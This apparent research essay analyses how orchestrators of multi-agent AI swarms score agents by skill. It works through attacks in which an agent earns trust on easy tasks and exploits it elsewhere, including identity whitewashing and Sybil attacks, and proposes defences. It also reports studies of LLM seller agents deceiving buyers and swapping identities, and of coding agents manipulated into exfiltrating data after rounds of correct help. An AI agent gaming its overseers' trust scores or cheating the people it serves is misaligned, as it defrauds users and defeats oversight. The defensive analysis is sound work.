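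Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a smaller pattern. After removing general capability, the analysis found a second component, named after Anthropic's Claude models, that describes models good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. The component was statistically borderline, but the difference would matter to an orchestrator assigning both kinds of work.

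These correlations probably overstate how similar the candidates for a job are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the largest component in such data will mostly reflect model size. An orchestrator usually chooses among several good models, and rarely between a large new one and a small old one.

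The correlation between skills depends on which models are compared. Suppose models vary in general ability with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each model's score in any one skill departs from its general level with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between two skills is then 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8. If only models of similar general ability are kept, so that the first standard deviation falls to 2, the correlation drops to 2² / (2² + 5²), or 0.14, although every model is as specialised as before. Skills can therefore correlate strongly across all models while the best few still differ in useful ways.

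### Routers against the best single model

Research on model routers tests whether those differences are large enough to exploit. A model router sends each question to one of several language models, usually after learning from their answers to earlier questions. This is a decision about which model to trust, though developers seldom call it that.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Most of the methods performed about equally well, and several, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Shihab and colleagues quote its average scores: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router, 73.1 for the best model on each dataset, and 91.6 for the best model on each question. The last two scores come from choosing models in hindsight. If each dataset counts as a skill, choosing perfectly by skill would gain 5.1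 points over the best single model, and the best router gained 3.9.

The much larger gain from choosing the best model for each question has proved hard to obtain. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers with very different designs on five benchmarks. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) reports that the top five differed by only 0.22 points on average, and that the best scored 10 to 30 points below what perfect choice would achieve. One of the simplest designs, which finds similar past questions and uses whichever model did well on them, was among the top two on every benchmark. Σ-Mem and EMS work in much the same way.

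Lee's own experiment comes closest to a test of ranking by skill with current models. Lee tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 98 questions of seven types, such as coding, mathematics and tool use. Each question appeared in Korean, English and Hindi, for 294 in all. Lee ran everything twice with settings that should have produced the same answers, but 5.4% of the results changed between right and wrong. The main analysis therefore gives a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly both times.

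| Choice of model | Questions right, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 245 |
| Best for each language | 248 |
| Best for each task type | 266 |
| Best for each task type and language | 268 |
| Best for each question | 274 |

Routing by task type alone accounts for 21 of the 29 additional correct answers that perfect routing could produce. Seven of the remaining eight were on coding questions, so coding may be too broad a category.

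Lee points out that these choices, like those on AppWorld, were made and scored on the same questions. Requiring two correct answers removes some of the luck within a run, but not the luck in which questions were included in the test, and each task type has only 14 distinct questions. By the same calculation as before, 14 equally good models that were right 83% of the time on independent questions would show a gain of about 18 questions by chance. Questions shared by all the models would lower that figure, while counting three translations of a question separately would raise it. The gain of 21 questions is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on new tasks.

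The saving in cost is more convincing. Lee's final method is a fixed table that assigns a model to each combination of task type and language, preferring the cheaper model when the difference in accuracy is unreliable. The table got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. Total costs changed by less than 4% between the two runs. An orchestrator could have good reason to use a record for each skill even if this only helped it find cheaper agents that were equally good.

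Shihab and colleagues tested how much a router can add by choosing a model for each question when the orchestrator has already chosen the best model for each kind of task. They used eight models of at most 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and scored the routers on held-out questions. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy by 9.7 to 30.7 points over the best model on each benchmark, but the strongest router raised it by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. After correcting for the number of models and routers compared, they could not rule out zero gain on any benchmark. The results suggest that routers benefit mostly from knowing the kind of task and gain little more from the particular question, though the figures may not carry over to stronger models.

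### Whether language models learn whom to trust

All these routers apply a fixed calculation to the record. In many swarms the orchestrator is itself a language model, which could in principle read the agents' histories and judge for itself. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models do this. Each model saw five earlier rounds of questions with answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong. It then saw both peers' answers to a new question and gave its own. Zhou and colleagues trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

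The training raised accuracy by teaching the models to judge their peers' current answers, not to use the peers' history. When the peers also showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5% of mathematics problems correctly. Zhou and colleagues then switched the peers' roles for the final question, so that the one with the perfect history was wrong. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse, but accuracy only fell to 81.1%. In coding it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%. The model still relied heavily on the peers' answers, and when both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7% in mathematics and 32.4% in coding.

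In Zhou and colleagues' method, the model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question using the profiles, without seeing the history. Separating these steps raised Qwen's accuracy in coding from 50.0% to 75.7% without any training, when the peers gave only their final answers. With a further reward for naming the reliable peer, and with the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen got every test question right in both subjects.

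That perfect score was possible because one peer was always right. Results in harder tests with four peers were mixed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 90% to 100% when three peers gave deliberately wrong answers, but lowered it from 90% to 85% when the peers tried to answer correctly. The test had only 40 questions, so the drop was two questions. In all these experiments one peer was the best choice whatever the question, so they provide evidence about learning whom to trust overall, but not for a particular skill.

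A good estimate of reliability doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job or pay for a backup. The scenarios stated the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choices. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, while the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%.

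Several models responded to new evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose too much protection both times, taking the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

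Some models also missed chances to build a useful record. In 15 scenarios, the better long-term choice was to accept a slightly worse immediate result to find out how good a particular partner was. For example, using one adviser's route would reveal whether that adviser was right, while reserving both advisers' routes would reveal only that at least one had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better long-term choice in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. An orchestrator that behaves like the two Claude models will learn little about how good its agents are at any skill.

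In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also told the models the exact probabilities of the partners' possible states, more than any record could supply. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. For such models, estimating trust more accurately may barely improve results unless a separate program uses the estimate to make the choice.

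## Earning trust in one skill and exploiting it in another

An orchestrator that borrows evidence across skills gives agents credit for skills they have never shown. Xia and Wang show that this makes cross-skill laundering very easy. An agent can use its record in an easy skill (the farm skill) to win tasks in a different one (the target skill), even if it can't do those tasks or doesn't intend to do them properly.

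### Winning bill-splitting tasks with one payment

Suppose a newcomer joins A, B and C. Call it D (a different agent from the D compared with E earlier). D has made one payment, which succeeded, and has never tried to split a bill. With $\beta$ at 0.5, its estimate for bill-splitting is

$$\frac{0 + 0.5\times 1}{0 + 0.5\times 1} = 1.$$

B's estimate is 0.83 and C's is 0.75, so D gets the next bill-splitting task. More generally, if an agent has made $n$ attempts in the farm skill with a success rate of $o$, and none in the target skill, its estimate for the target skill is

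$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\beta\, n\, o}{\beta\, n} = o.$$

The estimator is a weighted average, and D has no bill-splitting results to average with its payment. The weight on the payment therefore cancels, and D scores 1 whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 1. The number of payments also cancels, so a hundred successes would give D the same score as one.

A short record can even be an advantage. Suppose D succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and has to beat a rival whose estimated success rate is 0.94. D has an 80% chance of being ahead after one task, because a single success gives it a perfect record, but only about a 3% chance of being ahead after 24 tasks.

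The cancellation also weakens one of Xia and Wang's reasons for setting $\beta$ at 0.1. In their simulation, the attacker's rate of capturing the target skill rose from 0 to 0.34 as $\beta$ increased, and they chose 0.1 partly because the rate is still low there. But by their own algebra, a low $\beta$ gives no protection against an attacker with no record in the target skill.

D's record is true. D made the payment, a program confirmed it, and a trusted third party could sign a statement saying so. Attestation worked against exaggerated claims in Prakash's simulation, but, as Xia and Wang point out, it doesn't help here. The orchestrator draws the wrong conclusion from the record. It would give the same score to an honest newcomer that was very bad at splitting bills.

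Once D fails to split a bill, it has a record in that skill and the weights no longer cancel. Its estimate falls from 1 to 0.33, and B takes over. To win a second task after one failure, D would need at least 11 successful payments, and each further failure would raise that number by ten. D can take more if new identities are free, because it is easier to register again and make one more payment. It can also take more if results arrive late, because it may receive many bills before its first failure counts.

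### Adding attackers to the AppWorld log

Xia and Wang tested the attack by adding invented attackers to their log of 14 AppWorld agents and calculating which agent the router would choose. They didn't run any agents, so the experiment shows how the estimator treats an attacker's record, but not whether a real agent would build one.

The initial plan was for an agent to earn trust in simple_note, a note-taking app, and use it to win payment tasks in Venmo. But choosing agents by skill gained only 0.02 on that pair, so a critic could reply that a sensible defender wouldn't have chosen that way there. The revised plan targeted phone tasks instead, where the measured gain was 0.19. Success at notes and success at phone tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so a good record in one looks like good evidence about the other.

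Without borrowing, the router chose the best phone agent and regret was 0. At every tested $\beta$ from 0.05 up, it chose an attacker with no ability at phone tasks, and regret was 0.9357. The 0.05 is probably the smallest positive value tested, since any $\beta$ above zero has the same effect. The 0.9357 is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of regret as an average over skills, because failing at one of seven skills can add at most 1/7, or about 0.14. The figure appears to be the loss on phone tasks alone, which would come to about 0.13 when averaged over all seven skills.

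They tried four types of attacker:

| Attacker | Record | Won the phone tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Launderer | 24 perfect note tasks, no phone tasks | Yes |
| Whitewasher | 8 perfect note tasks under a new identity, no phone tasks | Yes |
| Sybil | 24 perfect note tasks split among up to six identities, no phone tasks | Yes |
| Sleeper | 24 perfect note tasks and some phone tasks | No |

The launderer, the whitewasher and the Sybil attacker succeeded because the estimate is the same after 24, eight or four note tasks. Extra identities don't raise the score, but they let the attacker continue after one fails. Funding patterns on ERC-8004 suggest that people already create identities in bulk.

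The sleeper lost because it had failed at some phone tasks, which lowered its estimate. A more patient sleeper could do phone tasks well until a valuable one arrived, building a good record in the target skill itself. It then wouldn't need evidence from other skills. Xia and Wang didn't test this version.

The attack can also mislead a defender checking whether scoring by skill is worthwhile. Once the launderer's record was in the log, the measured gain on phone tasks fell from +0.1922 to −0.0643. A defender who believed the second figure might go back to a global score, which would send even more work to the launderer.

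Judging by the reported numbers, the negative gain seems to come from comparing one agent's score on phone tasks with another's score on note tasks. If the attacker's competence at phone tasks is zero, a regret of 0.9357 means that the best honest agent scores 0.9357 on them. The launderer's overall average is 1, because it has attempted only note tasks, and subtracting 1 from 0.9357 gives −0.0643. The honest figure seems to have a similar flaw. Subtracting 0.1922 from 0.9357 leaves 0.7435, almost exactly the best overall agent's average across all seven apps, so part of the +0.19 may only mean that phone tasks were easier than the rest. Comparing the agents on phone tasks alone would have left out the launderer, since it had no results there.

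### Why measured correlation doesn't help

Adaptive coupling, which prevented harmful borrowing in Xia and Wang's simulations, failed against every attacker that had won the phone tasks with a fixed $\beta$. The correlation between notes and phone tasks is real among the honest agents it comes from, but it is not evidence that a newcomer follows the same pattern. An attacker can choose a farm skill because honest agents who are good at it tend to be good at the target.

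A lower correlation wouldn't have stopped the attack either. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.86, each note task gets a weight of 0.086 in the estimate for phone tasks. For an agent with no phone tasks, that weight cancels just as $\beta$ did, so a correlation of 0.01 would give the attacker the same perfect score.

Adaptive coupling may even widen the attack, because it doesn't confine borrowing to blocks the designer chose. The average correlation on AppWorld is 0.79, so an attacker who completes one note task perfectly could get a perfect estimate in most of the other apps.

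### How exposed each kind of score is

The effect of D's single payment depends on the kind of score. Suppose D's true success rate is 0.90 in payments and 0 in the other two skills, and the orchestrator uses plain success rates.

| Score | Regret before D joins | Regret after D joins | Skills D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.32 | 0.58 | All three |
| Separate for each skill | 0.05 | 0.05 | Payments |
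| Fixed coupling, β = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.28 | Payments and bill-splitting |

The global score is the most exposed because any easy task counts toward every skill. Separate records stop D from using its payments record to get bill-splitting work, since the router ignores agents with no score in that skill. D still takes over payments from B after one success, which is harmless here only because D is as good at payments as B. Borrowing gives the best results when everyone is honest, but like the global score, it lets D into bill-splitting. It is still less exposed than the global score because D's success at payments doesn't count toward coding.

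A score that adds up results, like the one in Σ-Mem, makes the attacker do more work at the start than one that averages them, but the attacker can still make up for later failures with more easy tasks. If a payment has a quarter of the weight of a bill-splitting task, B and C each score 4 for bill-splitting, while D scores 0.25. D would need 17 successful payments to overtake them. After that, four more payments would make up for each failure at splitting a bill.

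Keeping a separate record for each skill still allows a similar attack within one skill. An agent could make a hundred small payments correctly and steal the first large one. If the designer treats small and large payments as the same skill, the agent's record looks nearly perfect until the theft.

### Honest on cheap goods, dishonest on expensive ones

Researchers studying online markets described this version of the attack well before language-model agents existed. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call it value imbalance. If every rating counts equally, whatever the value of the sale, a seller can be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones. Similarly, a sensor in a network of devices could reliably answer requests that use little power but ignore those that drain its battery.

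Kerr and Cohen simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the attack under test. A cheating seller took the money and sent nothing, and the buyer found out 14 days later. Buyers always reported truthfully, so the ratings the attackers faced were at their most reliable. The table shows the average cheating seller's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

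| Reputation system | Cheating at random | Cheating on large sales |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh (reports passed on by neighbours) | 82% | 200% |
| Tran and Cohen (buyer's own experience only) | 122% | 146% |
| Basic Trunits (trust measured against the value of the sale) | 0% | 35% |

In three of the systems, sellers who cheated at random earned less than honest sellers, but those who cheated only on large sales earned more. A test with only random cheating would therefore have made these systems look safe. The sellers followed fixed scripts, and the figures come from one run per system, though Kerr and Cohen found that results varied little between runs. They did not tune the attack's settings, so a careful attacker might do better.

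Basic Trunits resisted the attack because a seller must hold units of trust in proportion to the value of each sale, and it loses them if it cheats. A seller therefore needs many small honest sales before it can make one large dishonest one. In Xia and Wang's estimator, by contrast, $\beta$ reduces the weight of an easy task within an average, which has no effect when the agent has no other results.

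Abandoning bad identities was even more profitable in most of the systems. Kerr and Cohen call this re-entry, while other researchers call it whitewashing (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). Under the beta system, sellers that never delivered anything and kept opening new accounts made 229% of an honest seller's profit. They also made honest sellers harder for buyers to find by offering every product for sale. A cross-skill launderer could do much the same by completing one easy task for each new identity.

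The cheats didn't need to know which reputation system they faced. When Kerr and Cohen let them run several attacks at once from separate accounts, the cheats earned at least 2.9 times an honest seller's profit under every system. Failed attacks cost them almost nothing, because an account with a bad reputation just stopped making sales.

### Whether language models do this unprompted

A scripted attacker can show that an attack would work, but not that an AI agent would choose it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that agents chose themselves. They simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, in five runs of ten rounds each. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them. Prices were fixed. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then rated the seller.

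A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 and sold for $3 if the seller described it honestly, or $8 if the seller passed it off as good. Cheating earned $6 per item, while honest sales earned $4 for a good product and $1 for a poor one. Lei and colleagues recorded what sellers did and also interviewed every seller in every round, offering a choice between an exploitative option and a compliant one. The sellers did not remember these interviews.

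| Exploitative option | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sell poor products if this is the final round | 100% |
| Take a new identity to clear bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Sell poor products before buyers have any history to go by | 43.4% |
| Cut prices to gain a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit weaknesses in reputation systems without explicit instruction. The interviews are weak evidence for this because the researchers told the sellers that their only goal was to maximise profit, and described each exploit in the questions. The question about the final round was hypothetical. In the question about new identities, the researchers told sellers that they had many bad reviews because of their own past fraud, whether or not this was true.

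The 23.2% for value imbalance is especially hard to interpret. The question was whether sellers would lower their prices to build a reputation, "potentially to leverage it later". Sellers in this market couldn't set prices, and an honest business might also start with low prices, so an agent that chose this option hadn't necessarily planned to cheat anyone.

The sellers' behavior is better evidence. In the runs with interviews, about 26% of the items they listed were poor products advertised as good, compared with about 13% in another set of runs with the same reputation system. Sellers also switched to a new identity about 11 times per run, out of 100 chances. They turned to deception more often in their written reasoning during the last three rounds, when a good reputation was about to lose its value.

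But these sellers cheated much less than a pure profit-maximiser, which would have cheated every time. Buyers had so much money that every item sold, so bad ratings never cost a seller anything. With its budget of $18 per round, a seller could earn $54 by cheating on everything but only $16 by selling good products honestly. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current models. Because the market had only one kind of product, the study couldn't test whether an agent would earn trust in one skill and exploit it in another.

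In *MiniRep*, Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on programming problems, scripting three of ten agents to build a reputation and then turn on the group. Their system beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions and tied in two. It won by only one to three points, and the best alternative in each condition still solved 78% to 82% of the problems. An attacker has less power when nine other agents answer the same question than when an orchestrator sends the whole task to one agent.

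Language models can also transfer trust from one kind of task to another without a formula for doing so. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a website that gives a coding agent correct help the agent can check, then presents a harmful action, such as sending data outside the company, as the next step. With no earlier help, the harmful request succeeded against Codex running GPT-5.5 in 25% of 56 simulated workplace settings. After five rounds of correct help, it succeeded in 85.7%. For ZCode, a coding agent running GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%.

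Being right about a technical problem doesn't give a website authority to approve a data transfer, so this attack resembles cross-skill laundering within a single session. But the attack didn't rely on earlier help alone. When Xu and colleagues removed the site's claims that official rules required the harmful step, the success rate against Codex fell to 12.5%, even after five rounds of correct help.

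## What limits the exploitation

D won a bill-splitting task with a single payment because the router treated borrowed trust like earned trust. The most direct remedy is an evidence gate, which gives an agent no borrowed trust in a skill until it has its own record in that skill. D has never split a bill, so with a gate its payment gives it no borrowed trust in bill splitting, and B gets the task.

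Xia and Wang compared the gate with three other defences on the AppWorld log, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The table shows the competence lost on phone tasks when a launderer or a whitewasher attacked.

| Defence | Loss on phone tasks |
|---|---|
| Adaptive coupling | 0.94 |
| Cap on borrowed evidence | 0.94 |
| Detection | 0.94 |
| Evidence gate | 0 |

Adaptive coupling and the cap only reduce the weight of the note tasks. They have no effect on an agent with no phone tasks, because that weight cancels. The detector flagged agents with a perfect record on note tasks and no record on phone tasks. This caught every attacker and no other agents, but a flag has no effect unless the router acts on it.

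The gate and the detector would work less well in an open market. All 14 honest agents had attempted the same 168 tasks, so they all had a record in phone tasks. The gate therefore had no honest agent to shut out, and the detector had none to flag by mistake. In a real swarm, an honest newcomer that had done only note tasks would look exactly like the launderer.

### Getting past the gate

The gate opens after one phone task, even a failed one. Suppose an agent has failed $m$ target tasks and completed $n$ farm tasks perfectly, and the best incumbent has a score of $s$. The agent wins the next target task if

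$$\frac{\beta n}{\beta n + m} > s, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{m\,s}{\beta(1-s)}.$$

With a failure in the denominator, $\beta$ and $n$ affect the score again. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the agent needs more than 40 farm tasks per failure to beat an incumbent with a score of 0.8, and more than 90 to beat one with a score of 0.9.

Xia and Wang found that an attacker with one failed phone task needed 64 perfect note tasks to win. Under the formula, 64 are enough only if the incumbent's score is below about 0.865. The best phone agent's own record seems to have been about 0.94, which would require 146 note tasks. Borrowing may explain the difference, since it would also pull that agent's estimate down towards weaker results in other apps.

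The attacker never won with two, four or eight failures, but Xia and Wang tested only up to 64 note tasks. The number of tasks required is proportional to the number of failures, so if 64 tasks make up for one failure, 128 make up for two and 512 for eight. The gate therefore forces an attacker to complete more tasks but sets no upper limit on what the attacker can achieve, and farm tasks are assumed to take little effort.

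Xia and Wang also conclude that the gate works best in pools where choosing agents by skill is most valuable, because those pools have strong incumbents. The formula supports only part of this. How hard the gate is to exploit depends on the incumbent's score in the target skill, and that score is just as high in a pool where one agent is excellent at everything, so that choosing by skill gains nothing.

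### What a prior changes

Xia and Wang describe limits on farm tasks and on $\beta$ as mathematically powerless against an agent with no target record. That is true of their estimator, but only because it has no prior. EMS, the voting system by Liu and colleagues, already includes one. With a prior of one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1 + s_{\text{own}} + \beta s_{\text{related}}}{2 + n_{\text{own}} + \beta n_{\text{related}}},$$

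where $s$ counts successes and $n$ attempts, in the skill itself and in the related one. D's farm tasks now have something to outweigh, so their number matters from the start.

Xia and Wang did not test this, so the figures below are a new calculation for bill-splitting in the running example, with $\beta$ at 0.5. The cap scales an agent's borrowed evidence down to the weight of one bill-splitting task.

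| Estimator | B | C | D after 1 payment | D after 6 | D after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior, no cap | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cap only | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prior only | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Prior and cap | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The cap alone has no effect on D, as Xia and Wang found. With the prior alone, D needs six successful payments to overtake B, so a rule that counted no more than five payments from a newcomer would prevent that. With both the cap and the prior, D's score can never exceed 0.67 and C keeps the task. A much stronger prior helps less than one might expect, because it also lowers the incumbents' scores. With a prior worth ten imaginary tasks, D would need 12 payments.

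The same prior would have made the AppWorld attack much more expensive. Suppose the best phone agent scored 0.94 over 24 tasks, the average number per app. The prior lowers its score to 0.90. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an attacker with no phone tasks would need 83 perfect note tasks to overtake it, where Xia and Wang's attacker needed one. (It would need fewer if borrowing lowers the incumbent's score.)

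However, the cap also shrinks B's record in payments, which was the orchestrator's best evidence that B is better than C at splitting bills. The orchestrator therefore goes back to choosing C, whose true success rate is 0.70 against B's 0.85. B overtakes C only if the cap is above five tasks, but D can overtake C once the cap is above about 1.8. No cap in this example both keeps D out and leads the orchestrator to choose the better honest agent.

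### Lucky successes and honest newcomers

An attacker can also pass the gate by succeeding once. Without a prior, one success in one attempt gives a score of 1, and a perfect record in the farm skill keeps it at 1. An agent that succeeds at the target skill with probability $p$ needs about $1/p$ identities on average to get one that succeeds on its first attempt, or five if $p$ is 0.2. The attack doesn't need borrowing, so it also works against separate records for each skill.

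A prior helps here too. One lucky success raises D only to 0.67, and D would need three in a row to overtake B. With a $p$ of 0.2, that happens to one identity in 125. But farm tasks can replace some of the lucky successes. With both the gate and the prior in place, D can overtake B with one lucky bill and four payments, or with one failed bill and 13 payments.

All of these routes depend on someone giving the attacker its first bill to split. Xia and Wang simply added the failed phone tasks to the log. If the router never picks an agent without a score for the task, it shuts out attackers, but it also shuts out every other agent new to the task. An honest agent that has made 200 payments without a mistake gets no more credit for bill-splitting than a stranger, although borrowing was supposed to help such agents. For a kind of task that no agent has tried, this rule prevents borrowing altogether.

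### Trial tasks

An orchestrator can let newcomers in by giving them a few tasks that it can check and where failure would do little harm. The number of trials determines how well this separates good agents from bad ones. If an agent must succeed in at least four of five trials, an honest agent with a success rate of 85% passes 84% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% passes 3% of the time. Requiring five out of five would keep out almost all weak agents but also turn away more than half of the good ones.

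Free identities weaken this test as well. At a 3% pass rate, an attacker needs about 32 identities on average to pass, and these use about 160 trial tasks, most of which fail. Each failure may do the orchestrator little harm, but the total harm may be significant. Where a task can safely be done twice, the orchestrator could also give it to an established agent and use only that agent's result. This doubles the work, and it isn't possible for a payment unless the newcomer's attempt is simulated.

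Like other tests, trials also don't stop a competent but dishonest agent from cheating on the first valuable task it gets afterwards.

### Ranking by a cautious estimate

The router can also account for the uncertainty in each score. It can rank agents by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true success rate probably exceeds, instead of by their estimated success rate. With the beta distribution, a natural choice is the 5th percentile, since there is only a 5% chance that the true rate is lower.

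| Agent | Estimate for bill-splitting | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| D after 1 payment | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| D after 6 payments | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| D after 10 payments | 0.86 | 0.61 |

These figures use the same prior as before and a $\beta$ of 0.5, without a cap or a gate. D now needs ten payments to win a bill-splitting task, up from six. Luck also helps much less, because an agent with no payments needs five successes in a row to overtake B, which an agent with a $p$ of 0.2 achieves once in 3,125 tries.

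The lower bound is reliable only if a successful payment should count as half a bill-splitting success. That assumption is false for D, yet 100 payments would give it a lower bound of 0.94. Cautious ranking therefore slows laundering but doesn't replace a gate or a cap on borrowed evidence.

Choosing the agent with the highest lower bound also favours incumbents, since a newcomer's short record gives it a low bound even if it is better than the incumbent. Programs that learn by trial often pick the option with the highest upper bound instead, which leads them to test options they have little data on. An orchestrator could use upper bounds for low-stakes tasks, which would then serve as trials, and lower bounds for high-stakes ones.

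### Limits on the value of a task

Another approach limits how much an agent can steal instead of predicting whether it will. The orchestrator might give a new agent bills of up to $10, and later bills worth up to half of what it has already split correctly. Payments wouldn't raise this limit, so D could make a thousand perfect payments and still get no bill above $10. To receive a $500 bill, it would first have to split $1,000 worth of bills correctly. The limit has to apply to the total of all the bills an agent is working on at once, or D could take fifty small ones and fail them all together.

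Basic Trunits, which did best against selective cheating in Kerr and Cohen's simulation, uses the same idea. For AI agents, the value would count separately for each skill, so success at payments could still help an agent get chosen to pay small bills without entitling it to pay large ones.

A patient agent can still build up its limit through honest work and then steal. But by then it has delivered at least twice the value of what it takes, and an agent that can do this usually has the skill in question. It is easier to take the first $10 and come back under a new name. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that also limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. Any limit per user protects the whole system only if one party can't easily pose as many users.

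### What no symmetric ranking can prevent

Xia and Wang don't claim to stop Sybil attacks. They cite a theorem from Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) about scores calculated from a network of ratings.

In the theorem, a reputation function assigns every agent a value based on a fixed network whose links show how much each agent trusts the others. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) explains that the function is symmetric if changing the agents' labels doesn't change their reputations, so only the pattern and strength of the links matter. An attacker may add fake identities, link them to one another as it likes, and divide among them the trust it has received from others, but it can't increase the total of that trust. The function is rank-sybilproof if this never lets any of the attacker's identities match or outrank an agent that previously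 ranked above the attacker.

According to the theorem, no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof except the useless one that ranks everybody equally. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version, in which every other symmetric function has at least one network where an attacker can improve their rank by adding a single fake identity.

A simple construction shows why the general result holds. The attacker creates a fake double of every agent in the network and links the doubles to one another exactly as the originals are linked. The two halves now differ only in their labels. A symmetric function ignores labels, so the attacker's double of the top-ranked agent gets the same score as the original.

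This rules out a perfectly safe public ranking that treats all agents alike and uses only their ratings of one another. It doesn't show that every attack on such a ranking succeeds or makes a profit, and it doesn't cover functions that score others from a particular agent's point of view. One such function uses maximum flow, the most trust that can pass along the links from the agent asking to the agent being scored. If the links from honest agents to an attacker's identities can carry only 5 units in total, none of those identities can score more than 5.

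Even this leaves room for an attack. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that many identities with modest scores can together obtain far more work than the attacker contributed. In the example, a thousand fakes could each score 5. AgentValve avoids this because payments to all the fakes must share the capacity of the same few links.

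EigenTrust is a less clear case. Traupman treats it as symmetric because its pre-trusted peers are the same for everyone who asks. But those peers are specified by name, so swapping the labels of a pre-trusted peer and an ordinary one would change the scores, and by the definition above the theorem doesn't apply. EigenTrust was still vulnerable in Traupman's simulations, where an attacker more than doubled its reputation by exchanging links with 50 fake identities.

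The theorem doesn't apply directly to Xia and Wang's estimator either. Their scores come from verified results, so a thousand fake identities can praise D without changing its score. Free identities still help an attacker, because each one brings a new chance to get lucky or to use a clean record to commit one theft. Any system that gives newcomers a chance gives an attacker one chance per identity. The theorem assumes that identities are free and doesn't cover what happens when they cost something.

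### Making newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how high that price has to be. In its model, the members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves and new ones take their place.

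With permanent names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and cooperation is nearly complete. If players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. One remedy is for everyone to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one mistake ends cooperation for the whole community.

A sturdier rule makes newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats it with probability $q$. A newcomer meets an established player with probability $1-\alpha$ and loses 2 if cheated. An established player meets a newcomer with probability $\alpha$ and gains 1 by cheating. Being established is therefore worth $q(2-\alpha)$ more per round than being new. A player who cheats an equal gains 1 now and, with probability $1-\alpha$,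 is still there next round to start again as a newcomer. Cheating stops paying when

$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q = 1.$$

If a tenth of the players change each round, $q$ is about 0.58. The average payoff is $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

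Dues can take many forms, such as accepting lower prices or delivering first. Friedman and Resnick's result implies that low-stakes starting periods are less efficient than dues that go to established players, because dues only transfer value, while low stakes waste it. But in their model, reputation only gives players a reason to behave well, and everyone is equally able to do so. Trial tasks for AI agents also reveal skill, a benefit that the model leaves out.

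The dues deter an agent like D only if they cost it money. The six payments it needs under the prior don't deter it if it earns its usual fee on each one. If it could steal $10 under each new name, the lost income or the fee for a name would have to exceed $10.

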